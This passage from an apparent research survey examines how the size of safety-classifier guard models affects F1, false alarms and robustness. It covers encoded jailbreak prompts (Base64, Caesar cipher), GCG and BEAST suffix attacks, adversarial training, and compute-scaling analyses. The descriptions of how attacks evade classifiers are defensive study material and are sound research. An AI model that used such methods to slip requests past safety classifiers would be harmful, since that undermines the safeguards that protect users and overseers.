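One subset of *TRACE* is closer to a jailbreak test. Its prompts hide the request in a code such as Base64, which rewrites text as letters and digits, or a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. On this subset, F1 falls sharply for nearly all the stronger guards, and larger guards do not consistently do better.

| Guard | Sizes | Encoded prompts | Their reasoning traces | Their answers |
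|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 2.3 → 4.6 | 38.2 → 15.3 | 42.3 → 29.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 2.4 → 43.5 | 0.0 → 3.7 | 18.2 → 5.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 46.0 → 48.4 | 5.5 → 38.9 | 11.1 → 35.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 47.3 → 47.3 | 55.5 → 55.5 | 40.1 → 40.1 |

Qwen3Guard's rise on prompts looks like strong evidence that size helps against disguised requests. ShieldGemma's scores suggest a less impressive explanation. Both sizes have exactly the same F1, to two decimal places, on all three kinds of text and in both languages, which would be almost impossible unless both guards flagged everything. If a share $h$ of the items is harmful, flagging everything gives

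$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

The 8B Qwen3Guard scores lower than this on encoded prompts, and the 8B YuFeng-XGuard scores barely higher. They may simply have learned that strings of code are suspicious.

The formula also casts doubt on the labels. An F1 of 47.3 implies that $h$ is about 0.31, so the labellers marked more than two thirds of the encoded prompts as harmless, even though all of them come from a collection of harmful requests. The labelling models probably could not decode many of these prompts, in which case a guard that correctly flagged one was scored as wrong. Because of these doubtful labels, and because the subset seems to hold only a few hundred items, the results can't establish whether larger guards are more robust.

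### Does YuFeng-XGuard lead because it had more data?

*TRACE* also compares two guards that share a base model, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard-8B was trained on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on 2.80 million. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores 8.5 points higher on reasoning traces and 2.5 higher on answers, but 0.2 lower on prompts. *TRACE* says that more data may improve safety judgements, but calls the result suggestive rather than causal because data quality, labelling and fine-tuning also differed.

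There are at least four other possible explanations for the lead:

- **Sources.** Each team assembled its own data, and YuFeng-XGuard's extra 1.6 million examples are not an extension of Qwen3Guard's set. They may cover different harms or contain more long texts.
- **Labels.** The two teams applied different policies. Qwen3Guard also has its "controversial" label, and the choice of how to count it changes F1 by more than ten points on some benchmarks.
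- **Explanations.** YuFeng-XGuard's training taught it to explain its verdicts as well as give them, which may help with long reasoning traces.
- **Closeness to the test.** At least five of YuFeng-XGuard's developers also worked on S-Eval, the source of the harmful prompts. Their idea of what counts as harmful may be closer to the benchmark's.

A third Alibaba guard, Octopus, gives reason to doubt that the amount of training data explains the lead on traces. Its developers trained it on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, about a sixth of Qwen3Guard's total, but it scored 80.1 on traces against 75.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B. This is not a controlled comparison either, because Octopus has 14 billion parameters and an older base model. Octopus also scored lower than Qwen3Guard-8B on prompts (82.6 against 88.4), so closeness to S-Eval does not help everywhere.

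The pattern is different for the 0.6B versions of the two guards, where YuFeng-XGuard leads by 2.8 points on prompts and 4.8 on traces, but by only 0.1 on answers. If data volume were the main cause, it would have to help small models with prompts and large ones with answers, which is possible but not an obvious prediction.

### UniGuard: size hardly matters on unfamiliar formats

The families above were trained and tested on roughly the same kinds of text. A guard may also have to judge a log of an AI agent's actions, or check behaviour against a policy absent from its training data. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained guards to handle such changes of format and repeated the training at three sizes.

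They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model present each one in several formats: a conversation, logs of a single agent's actions, and logs of several agents working together. A leak of private data, for instance, might appear as a user's request, as a tool call by an agent, or as a message from one agent to another. With the original prompts and responses, this made 8,482 training texts. The loss function has three parts:

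$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong verdicts. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$ pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats and pushes those of different cases apart. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ penalises the guard for being more or less confident than its results on the other versions of the same case justify.

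Each UniGuard model started as the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. The tests were ATBench, which contains logs of agents using tools, and PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, where each item comes with a different policy.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 | 28.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
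| UniGuard 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| UniGuard 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 69.2 |

The extra training raised the 0.6B guard's average by 45 points, while making the model 13 times larger added half a point. Other changes to the training also mattered far more than size. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the 0.6B guard's average by 20.5 points, and adding examples with explicit policies raised its PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that larger models bring small gains but scale alone does not account for the results.

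This is consistent with the larger gains in *TRACE*. The Qwen3Guard models failed on ATBench at both sizes, so the main obstacle there was the unfamiliar format, and training on a few thousand examples largely removed that obstacle. Those examples came from only 1,000 cases, which may have been too few for a larger model to learn more than the small one. The training settings may also have favoured the small model, if the team reused settings tuned for the 0.6B version.

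F1 could also obscure differences between the models. If about half the items in ATBench are harmful, all three UniGuard models score about the same on it as a guard that flagged everything. They are clearly not flagging everything, since their confidence matches their accuracy fairly well, but a larger model could have a much lower false-positive rate than a smaller one without a noticeably higher F1.

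### The Polyglot guards: similar F1, half the false alarms

The Polyglot guards' false alarms changed much more with size than their F1 did. Exstill, a company designing a chip for small language models, built the guards at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested them and Qwen3Guard on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. They also used PHTest and the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

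| Measure | Polyglot 1.7B | Polyglot 4B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, English prompts | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| F1, English responses | 82.6 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | 20.0% | 9.8% | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench | 14.9% | 7.2% | 72.7% | 82.2% |

The larger Polyglot guard scores about one F1 point higher than the smaller one and flags half as many harmless prompts on both sets. A stricter threshold alone probably does not explain the drop in false alarms, because F1 also rose. The result agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers raise fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry.

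A larger guard does not always raise fewer false alarms. Of the two Qwen3Guard models, the larger one flagged fewer harmless prompts on PHTest, but its rate on OR-Bench was 9.5 percentage points higher. With a thousand prompts, that difference is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Results on OR-Bench differ far more between families than between sizes. Qwen3Guard's way of pairing examples may be partly responsible. The bomb and cake pair teaches a guard that "make" is harmless but leaves "bomb" as a reliable sign of danger. OR-Bench is full of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the treatment of "controversial" verdicts could also affect the rates.

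The Polyglot comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that the developers tested their own guards, and their company has an interest in persuading customers to want the larger one. On an ordinary graphics processor, they measured 39.0 milliseconds per verdict for a 4B model and 26.8 for a 1.7B model. They estimate that their chip, which has not yet been manufactured, would cut these times to 1.00 and 0.70 milliseconds, so speed would no longer be a reason to choose the smaller guard. However, their F1 scores for Qwen3Guard are close to the Qwen team's own, which is some reassurance about the method. The second weakness is that the two guards have different architectures, each designed for its own version of the chip, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

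### HaloGuard 1.0: an open constitutional classifier

The guards discussed so far mostly follow a list of harm categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's constitution-based approach in models that anyone can download. Astroware AI built these input classifiers from Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

The constitution has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. By comparison, Anthropic's scaling experiments covered only chemical weapons. For every harmful subcategory, the team generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the user's intention. For example, a request for help spreading ransomware might be paired with a question about how a hospital can recover from it. These pairs are stricter than the bomb and cake pair because the guard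 can't separate the two prompts by subject.

The team also added ordinary harmless prompts, jailbreak disguises and other text transformations, and produced examples in 46 languages. They included both harmless and harmful examples in each language. If they had translated only attacks, the guard might have learned to treat a foreign language as a sign of an attack. The full corpus has 1,259,451 prompts, including those set aside for testing.

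On seven public prompt benchmarks, the same seven that the Qwen team used for English, the developers report these averages:

| Measure | 0.8B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The larger model again scores about one F1 point higher and raises fewer false alarms, this time about a fifth fewer. The developers say the 4B guard's extra capacity improves precision rather than recall.

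HaloGuard's corpus is about the same size as Qwen3Guard's, yet the 0.8B HaloGuard has a higher average F1 than the 90.0 reported for the 8B Qwen3Guard on the same benchmarks. The harmless counterparts in HaloGuard's corpus may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's classifiers also became much more robust when trained on harmless text about dangerous subjects. But the base models belong to different generations and each team ran its own tests, which could also affect the comparison.

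There may not be much room left for improvement on these benchmarks. When the developers examined the 0.8B and 4B guards' remaining errors, they judged that most of what counted as missed harmful prompts were mislabeled. If they are right, label errors could be hiding part of the larger guard's advantage.

### How the families compare

The table compares models of different sizes within each family. A dash in the false-positive column means that the comparison uses only F1. Most of the general benchmarks, such as WildGuardTest, include at least some adversarial prompts mixed with ordinary ones. None of the comparisons measures the TPR on jailbreaks at a fixed FPR.

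| Family | Sizes | Held fixed | Change in accuracy (F1) | Change in false positives | Jailbreaks tested by size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | Training data | English prompts 88.1 → 90.0; responses 82.0 → 83.9 | 0.6B → 4B only: PHTest 29.2% → 23.8%; OR-Bench 72.7% → 82.2% | Encoded requests, with doubtful labels |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | Training data | Prompts 83.5 → 91.2; traces 65.9 → 82.6 | – | Encoded requests, with doubtful labels |
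| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | Training data | Prompts 88.2 → 88.3; traces 76.6 → 84.3 | – | Encoded requests, with doubtful labels |
| UniGuard | 0.6B → 8B | The 1,000 added cases | Average on unfamiliar formats 68.7 → 69.2 | – | No |
| Polyglot | 1.7B → 4B | Safety policy and test items, but not architecture | English prompts 88.0 → 88.9; responses 82.6 → 83.5 | PHTest 20.0% → 9.8%; OR-Bench 14.9% → 7.2% | Only within general benchmarks |
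| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B → 4B | Constitution and corpus | Prompts 90.9 → 92.0 | Average 4.3% → 3.5% | Only within general benchmarks |

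## Pythia classifiers under attack: size and adversarial training

The comparisons of guard families mostly use fixed test sets and two or three sizes per family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) instead attacked every classifier individually, and their largest classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as their smallest. Most of their classifiers do simple tasks, such as detecting spam, and none flags harmful requests. The study is still the most controlled public study of how classifier size affects robustness under active attack.

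Larger Pythia classifiers were not reliably harder to fool than smaller ones unless they were also trained on attacks. With that training, larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

### One family, ten sizes, six tasks

Pythia is a family of language models made for research on scaling. Howe and colleagues used ten of them, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten have a similar architecture and were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. In Anthropic's size experiment, by contrast, the larger models had also been trained on more text.

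The team turned each model into a classifier by replacing its next-token prediction layer with a small layer that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which covers nearly all the guards discussed so far. The team fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task, usually with at least three random seeds.

The table gives the lowest accuracy across these repeated runs, before any attack.

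| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6M | 11.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

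On the first four tasks, even the smallest classifier is accurate, so its failures under attack show a lack of robustness. On the last two, no model reached 75% accuracy, and guessing would give about 50%.

The team repeated some experiments with Qwen2.5, a more capable model family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This comparison is less controlled because Alibaba has not released the training data and the models went through several stages of training after pretraining.

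### Measuring the strength of an attack

Each attack adds a string of 10 or 25 tokens to the text. The correct label stays the same, because an email that advertises life insurance is still spam with ten odd words at the end. GCG, the strongest attack, needs access to the classifier's weights and was run separately on every text. BEAST is weaker and does not need the weights. RandomToken, the baseline, tries random strings.

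Attack success rate has a narrower meaning here than in tests of whole chatbots:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{texts classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{texts classified correctly before the attack}}$$

Leaving out texts that the classifier already got wrong keeps a lack of ability from looking like a lack of robustness.

All three attacks work in steps, called iterations, and more iterations make an attack stronger. The team also measured attacks in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations they take. An iteration against a larger classifier takes more FLOPs because the attacker has to run the classifier. To compare sizes fairly, the team divided the attack's FLOPs by those used to pretrain the model, which they estimated from the number of parameters $N$ and pretraining tokens $D$:

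$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6ND = 6 \times N \times 300 \text{ billion} = 1.8 \times 10^{12}\,N$$

The compute per iteration is also proportional to $N$, so a given number of iterations uses the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model.

### Without adversarial training, size is an unreliable defence

Howe and colleagues first attacked classifiers trained only on ordinary examples. The larger Pythia classifiers were more robust on average, but the benefit varied greatly from task to task. On IMDB, GCG had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest classifier and under 20% against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter classifier than against one with 124 million parameters. On WordLength, size did not seem to add any robustness.

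Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Size seemed to help on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is because larger models generated much of the Qwen2.5 pretraining data. Training on that text may have made the small models as robust as the large ones on an easy task like Spam, but not on a hard one like Harmless.

Extra compute helped the attacker much more reliably. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attack compute, the team's fits have the form

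$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success. With $a = 1$, doubling the compute would double the odds. Larger classifiers often had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less. In some cases, such as BEAST attacks on Spam, $a$ was instead larger for the larger Pythia classifiers.

Chance also had a large effect on robustness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, compared classifiers built from different checkpoints of the same model, all saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The checkpoints should be almost equally capable, but the classifiers' robustness differed considerably. The team found that such random factors could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

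This is a reason for caution about the guard families, where a developer typically releases one trained guard per size. The 8B Qwen3Guard is twice the size of the 4B, and a second training run at each size might change which one is more robust under attack. Chance may matter less for guards trained on hostile examples, since results in the Pythia experiments varied most without such training.

### How a round of adversarial training works

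Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifier and repeats three steps:

1. Attack 200 texts from the training set, using the current version of the classifier, and add them to a pool with their correct labels.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 ordinary examples.
3. Train the classifier on these 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.

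The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 ordinary ones. By the fourth round, 800 of the 1,000 texts are attacked. After that, the pool of attacked texts holds more than 800, and the selection favours recent texts and those the classifier gets most badly wrong.

The attack also gets stronger as training goes on, because a fixed attack would soon stop succeeding. For GCG, the number of iterations in round $r$ out of $R$ is

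$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}\,(64 - 8)$$

The team trained the smallest classifiers for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, aiming to use a similar amount of compute at every size.

Adversarial training worked well at every classifier size. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought the rate below 5% for all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

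### Larger classifiers need fewer examples but more compute

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more compute, and so did training overall. Small and large classifiers improved at similar rates, so any large classifier that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

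Part of the large classifiers' apparent efficiency may come from the quality of their training examples, because the training schedules differ. By the formula above, the round-five attack runs for about 13 iterations against a small classifier on the 60-round schedule and 64 against a large one on the five-round schedule. Both have seen the same number of attacked texts by then, but the large classifier's come from stronger attacks.

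The earlier experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters on the same number of new attacked texts per round, with 10-iteration GCG attacks, and the larger classifiers still became robust faster. The larger ones also seemed to level off at a higher robustness after 30 rounds, though the team warned that the small models might need many more rounds. In the later experiments, the smallest models had 60 rounds and also got below 5%.

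The choice of classifier size for adversarial training therefore depends on whether attacks or compute are scarcer. A larger classifier makes better use of each example, which matters when people have to write the attacks and each one is expensive. When a program can generate attacks cheaply, a small classifier can reach the same robustness to those attacks with less compute.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

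A real attacker is unlikely to use the exact attack that the developer used in training, so Howe and colleagues tested the Pythia classifiers against other attacks.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Robustness carried over at all sizes |
| GCG | BEAST | Carried over at all sizes, with no advantage from size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small classifiers; larger ones gained less |
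| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Large classifiers kept most of their robustness; smaller ones improved slowly or levelled off |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start of the text | No size was reliably robust |

Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models generally seem to handle changes in the attack better. The table supports this mainly for one modest change, moving the attack string from the end of the text to near the end. When the string moved to the start, training with it at the end did not reliably protect even the largest classifiers. The team ran that test with a single random seed because it was expensive.

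The RandomToken result also changed between versions of the work. In the earlier experiments, only the larger classifiers became more robust to GCG after training on random strings. In the later ones, which used stronger attacks and a different training schedule, the small classifiers gained more. The team suggests that learning something simple, such as ignoring strange endings, is enough to reduce the attack success rate on a small classifier from almost 100%, but that a larger classifier with a lower initial rate would need to learn something more sophisticated. The reversal makes it hard to draw a general conclusion about size from this pair of attacks.

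Anthropic's larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which agrees with the Pythia result when the attack's position changed slightly. The failure against attacks at the start of the text shows that adversarial training can help only narrowly at any classifier size. A developer who trains on one form of attack shouldn't assume that a larger classifier will handle the others.

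### Who gains more from extra compute?

Both sides can spend more, so the team also compared the attacker's costs with the developer's. For each Pythia size on Spam, they plotted the compute needed to reach a 2% attack success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope $s$ means

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $A$ is the attack compute, $D$ the compute spent on adversarial training, and $c$ a constant for each size. The slope was below 1 for every size. If the developer doubles $D$, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling $A$. With $s = 0.5$, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training would force the attacker only to double the attack. The slope was lower still when the attacker used a new attack or put the string somewhere else.

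For a classifier of fixed size, the attacker has the advantage when both sides increase their compute. But the developer can also switch to a larger classifier. Adversarial training was more effective on larger classifiers, so their curves are higher on the plot. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacks could eventually require more compute than defence.

This forecast is conditional, since the attacker had the advantage at every size studied. The comparison is also between the compute for adversarial training, which the developer does once, and the compute for attacking a single text. Even if breaking one text took a huge amount of compute, the developer would still have used far more in total, and an attacker may need only one success.

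### The 2026 reanalysis

Howe and colleagues mainly used plots to show how classifier size affects the compute needed for defence. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used their published data to estimate how fast that compute rises with size. The estimates cover eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and four tasks: Spam, IMDB, PasswordMatch and WordLength.

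Canale preregistered the analysis by publishing the plan, code and decision rule before examining the outcomes. Preregistration prevents an author from choosing the method that gives the most interesting answer. It protects less here than in a new experiment, because Howe and colleagues had already published plots of the same data.

The hypothesis is that the compute $B$ needed to make a classifier robust follows a power law in its size $N$:

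$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

Canale compares the compute needed for defence with pretraining compute, which is proportional to $N$ for Pythia. The ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute is therefore proportional to $N^{\alpha - 1}$. It falls with model size if $\alpha$ is below 1 and rises if $\alpha$ is above 1.

Canale measured $B$ by adding up the compute for training and for finding the attacked examples. The count stops when a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeds on at most 10% of texts, provided the next saved checkpoint tested also meets this target. Accuracy on ordinary texts must stay within 2 points of its starting value.

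The decision rule uses a 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$, widened to allow for the fact that there are eight analyses (four tasks, each with two kinds of training attack):

- If the whole interval is below 0.9, the verdict is "scaling helps".
- If it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, defence "keeps pace" with size.
- If it is above 1.1, the verdict is "alignment debt".
- Any other interval leaves the question undetermined.

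Spam was the primary task. These are the results for classifiers that trained against GCG:

| Task | Sizes | Runs | $\alpha$ | 95% interval | Widened interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| IMDB | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
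| WordLength | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

The smallest classifier is missing from IMDB and WordLength because its accuracy before the attack was below 90%.

All four estimates are well below 1, though Spam only just meets the rule, with an upper limit of 0.89 against a cutoff of 0.9. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and leaving out one model size at a time gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on one choice of target or one unusual model.

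The classifiers trained against RandomToken never reached the target. Their lowest attack success rates under GCG were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent for them. The favourable trend depends on training against a strong enough attack.

### What an exponent of 0.60 means

The largest classifier in the reanalysis has about 342 times as many parameters as the smallest. On Spam, the fitted relation gives

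$$\frac{B(2.6\text{ billion})}{B(7.6\text{ million})} \approx 342^{0.60} \approx 33$$

The larger classifier needs about 33 times as much compute to reach the same target. Using the ends of the 95% interval instead of 0.60 gives a range of roughly 12 to 95 times. As a share of pretraining compute, the larger classifier needs about a tenth of what the smaller one does, because $342^{-0.40} \approx 0.1$. This agrees with the shares Canale reports, about 0.3% for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest.

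When model size doubles, the compute rises by about 52% but falls by about 24% as a share of pretraining compute. The number of training examples falls by about 25%, since Canale finds that it is proportional to $N^{-0.42}$. This quantifies the sample efficiency that Howe and colleagues observed. The exponents for compute and examples are consistent, because compute per example is roughly proportional to $N$, and $1 - 0.42 = 0.58$ is close to the compute exponent of 0.60.

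The claim that scaling helps can sound more favourable than it is, because it is based on comparing adversarial training compute with pretraining compute. A guard developer usually downloads a pretrained model and supplies only the compute for further training. For that developer, a larger classifier still takes more compute to make robust and to run on every message.

The exponent does lend some support to Howe and colleagues' long-run forecast. A 128-iteration attack costs an amount proportional to $N$, while the defence that keeps its success rate at 10% or less costs an amount proportional to $N^{0.60}$. Combining the two gives

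$$A \propto N \propto D^{\,1/0.60} \approx D^{\,1.7}$$

A developer who moves to larger classifiers, instead of training one classifier for longer, would then increase the compute an attacker needs faster than the compute used for adversarial training. If the developer also had to do the pretraining, which makes up more than 99% of the total compute, the two sides' compute would grow at about the same rate. This calculation assumes that the Spam exponent holds at larger sizes. Canale found that the attacker's compute seemed to rise more steeply among the larger models, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.06$).

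### The limits of the reanalysis

Canale reports one deviation from the registered plan. The registered code calculated the widened interval only for the primary Spam analysis, so Canale calculated the intervals for the other analyses afterwards with the same functions. This is unlikely to have affected the verdicts much, because the formula was already fixed.

The changing training schedule is a more serious problem. Smaller classifiers trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. They may have spent many early rounds on attacks too weak for them to learn much from, which would inflate their training compute and make the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes shared a 60-round schedule, and a fit to these alone gave an exponent of 0.25. This is even lower than the exponent for the full set, but its 95% interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to rule out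 a bias in the full set.

Spam also had only two runs per size. Each run alone gave an undetermined verdict, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.55. Canale limits the conclusion to one kind of attack on one family of fine-tuned classifiers, and makes no claim about chatbots or other risks.

### Do spam and film reviews tell us anything about safety?

A Pythia spam filter and a guard model have much the same design, and both face people trying to make them misclassify text. Howe and colleagues point out that the robustness of moderation filters matters in practice. The finding that chance can affect robustness more than doubling a model's size probably also applies to guard models, at least before adversarial training.

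The size trends are less certain to carry over. A 7.6-million-parameter model can detect spam with 98% accuracy, so the task requires little knowledge that only a larger model would have. Anthropic's larger classifiers, by contrast, seem to have benefited from greater knowledge of chemistry. If so, the easy Pythia tasks probably understate the benefit of size.

Results on Harmless, the closest of the six tasks to safety classification, give this view some support. Size seemed to help Qwen2.5 on Harmless but not on Spam. After adversarial training, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier could handle an attack string in a slightly different position on Spam, but not on Harmless. However, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier was only 71% accurate on Harmless before any attack. The reanalysis left Harmless out, so its exponents come only from tasks less similar to safety classification.

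The attacks also differ from most jailbreaks in that they add a string of odd tokens and leave the original request intact. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers often reworded their questions until they seemed harmless. Recognising a disguised request takes more understanding than ignoring odd tokens at the end, so the exponent for attacks that change the wording may be well above or below 0.60.

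Howe and colleagues attacked texts of both classes, making spam look genuine and genuine email look like spam, and counted both kinds of error together. An attacker facing a guard, by contrast, usually cares only about getting harmful text through. The guard could learn to block anything with a strange ending, which would stop the attack with little effect on ordinary users. A Pythia classifier could not use that shortcut, because the attack strings appeared in both classes. However, none of the experiments compared sizes at a fixed false-positive rate.

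One experiment did involve harmful requests, but it tested chatbots' refusals instead of classifiers. GCG succeeded less often against each larger Qwen2.5 chat model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues attribute this steady trend to the safety training the models had already received, and compare it to the curves for their adversarially trained classifiers. Before any attack, the smallest chat model refused 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, so the attack success rates at different sizes were measured on different sets of requests.

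## HarmAug: varying the classifier, the generator and the data volume

Unlike the Pythia experiments, *HarmAug* (Lee et al., released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025) involved a generator. It varied classifier size, the generator and the amount of synthetic data, one at a time, with Llama Guard 3 as the labeller throughout. Larger classifiers scored higher within one model family, the smallest of six generators gave the best training data by one metric, and adding more synthetic data helped less and less.

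These results concern ordinary accuracy. Lee and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests only on the finished classifier and its labeller, so the tests can't show how classifier size, generator size or the amount of synthetic data affects robustness.

### Three training examples from each instruction

Lee and colleagues wanted a classifier small enough to run on a phone, so they used distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The teacher was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million.

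The team started with the training part of WildGuardMix, an existing dataset of labelled prompts and responses. They thought its harmful instructions were too alike, so they added synthetic ones in four steps:

1. The generator, usually the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, reads a few examples from WildGuardMix and writes a new harmful instruction. The team collected 100,000 of these.
2. Llama 3 8B writes a refusal to each instruction, and a different 7-billion-parameter model writes a harmful answer.
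3. Each instruction enters the training set three times: with the refusal, with the harmful answer and with no answer.
4. Llama Guard 3 labels each version as harmful if its score is above 0.5.

This makes 300,000 synthetic examples. The ones with no answer train the student to judge a prompt on its own. Without them, the student's average AUPRC fell from 0.836 to 0.763. Training on only the other 200,000 synthetic examples therefore gave a worse classifier than using no synthetic data at all, which scored 0.796.

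The student minimises this loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, q_i\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(q_i,\,c_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for example $i$, and $c_i$ is the example's label. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. The team gave the two parts equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$).

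They also tried different ways of presenting the teacher's probabilities, and plain yes-or-no verdicts worked best. If $t$ is the teacher's verdict, the loss for one example then simplifies to

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log q(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log q(c)$$

The teacher assigns the label $c$ to synthetic examples, so on these the student learns only to match the teacher. For WildGuardMix examples, $c$ comes from the dataset. If this label differs from the teacher's, the loss is lowest when the student outputs a probability of 0.5.

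### Why the student outscored its labeller

The finished student was about a twentieth of the size of the model that labelled its data, but had a higher average AUPRC. The table gives the AUPRC on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Student without synthetic data | Student with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
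| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The student's lead in the average comes entirely from ToxicChat. Over the other three benchmarks, the student averages 0.863 and the teacher 0.867, although Lee and colleagues also published a second, slightly lower set of teacher scores that would put the student ahead by 0.002. Matching a model 18 times larger is still a good result, but the student beat the teacher only on WildGuardMix, by 0.014, and on ToxicChat, where the teacher does unusually badly. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, does badly on ToxicChat in later tests too. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), it scored 0.30 there, compared with 0.55 for YuFeng-XGuard, which has the same number of parameters.

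The student was already ahead of the teacher without the synthetic data, so that data can't be the main reason for the lead. A more likely reason is that the student also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels, which could correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

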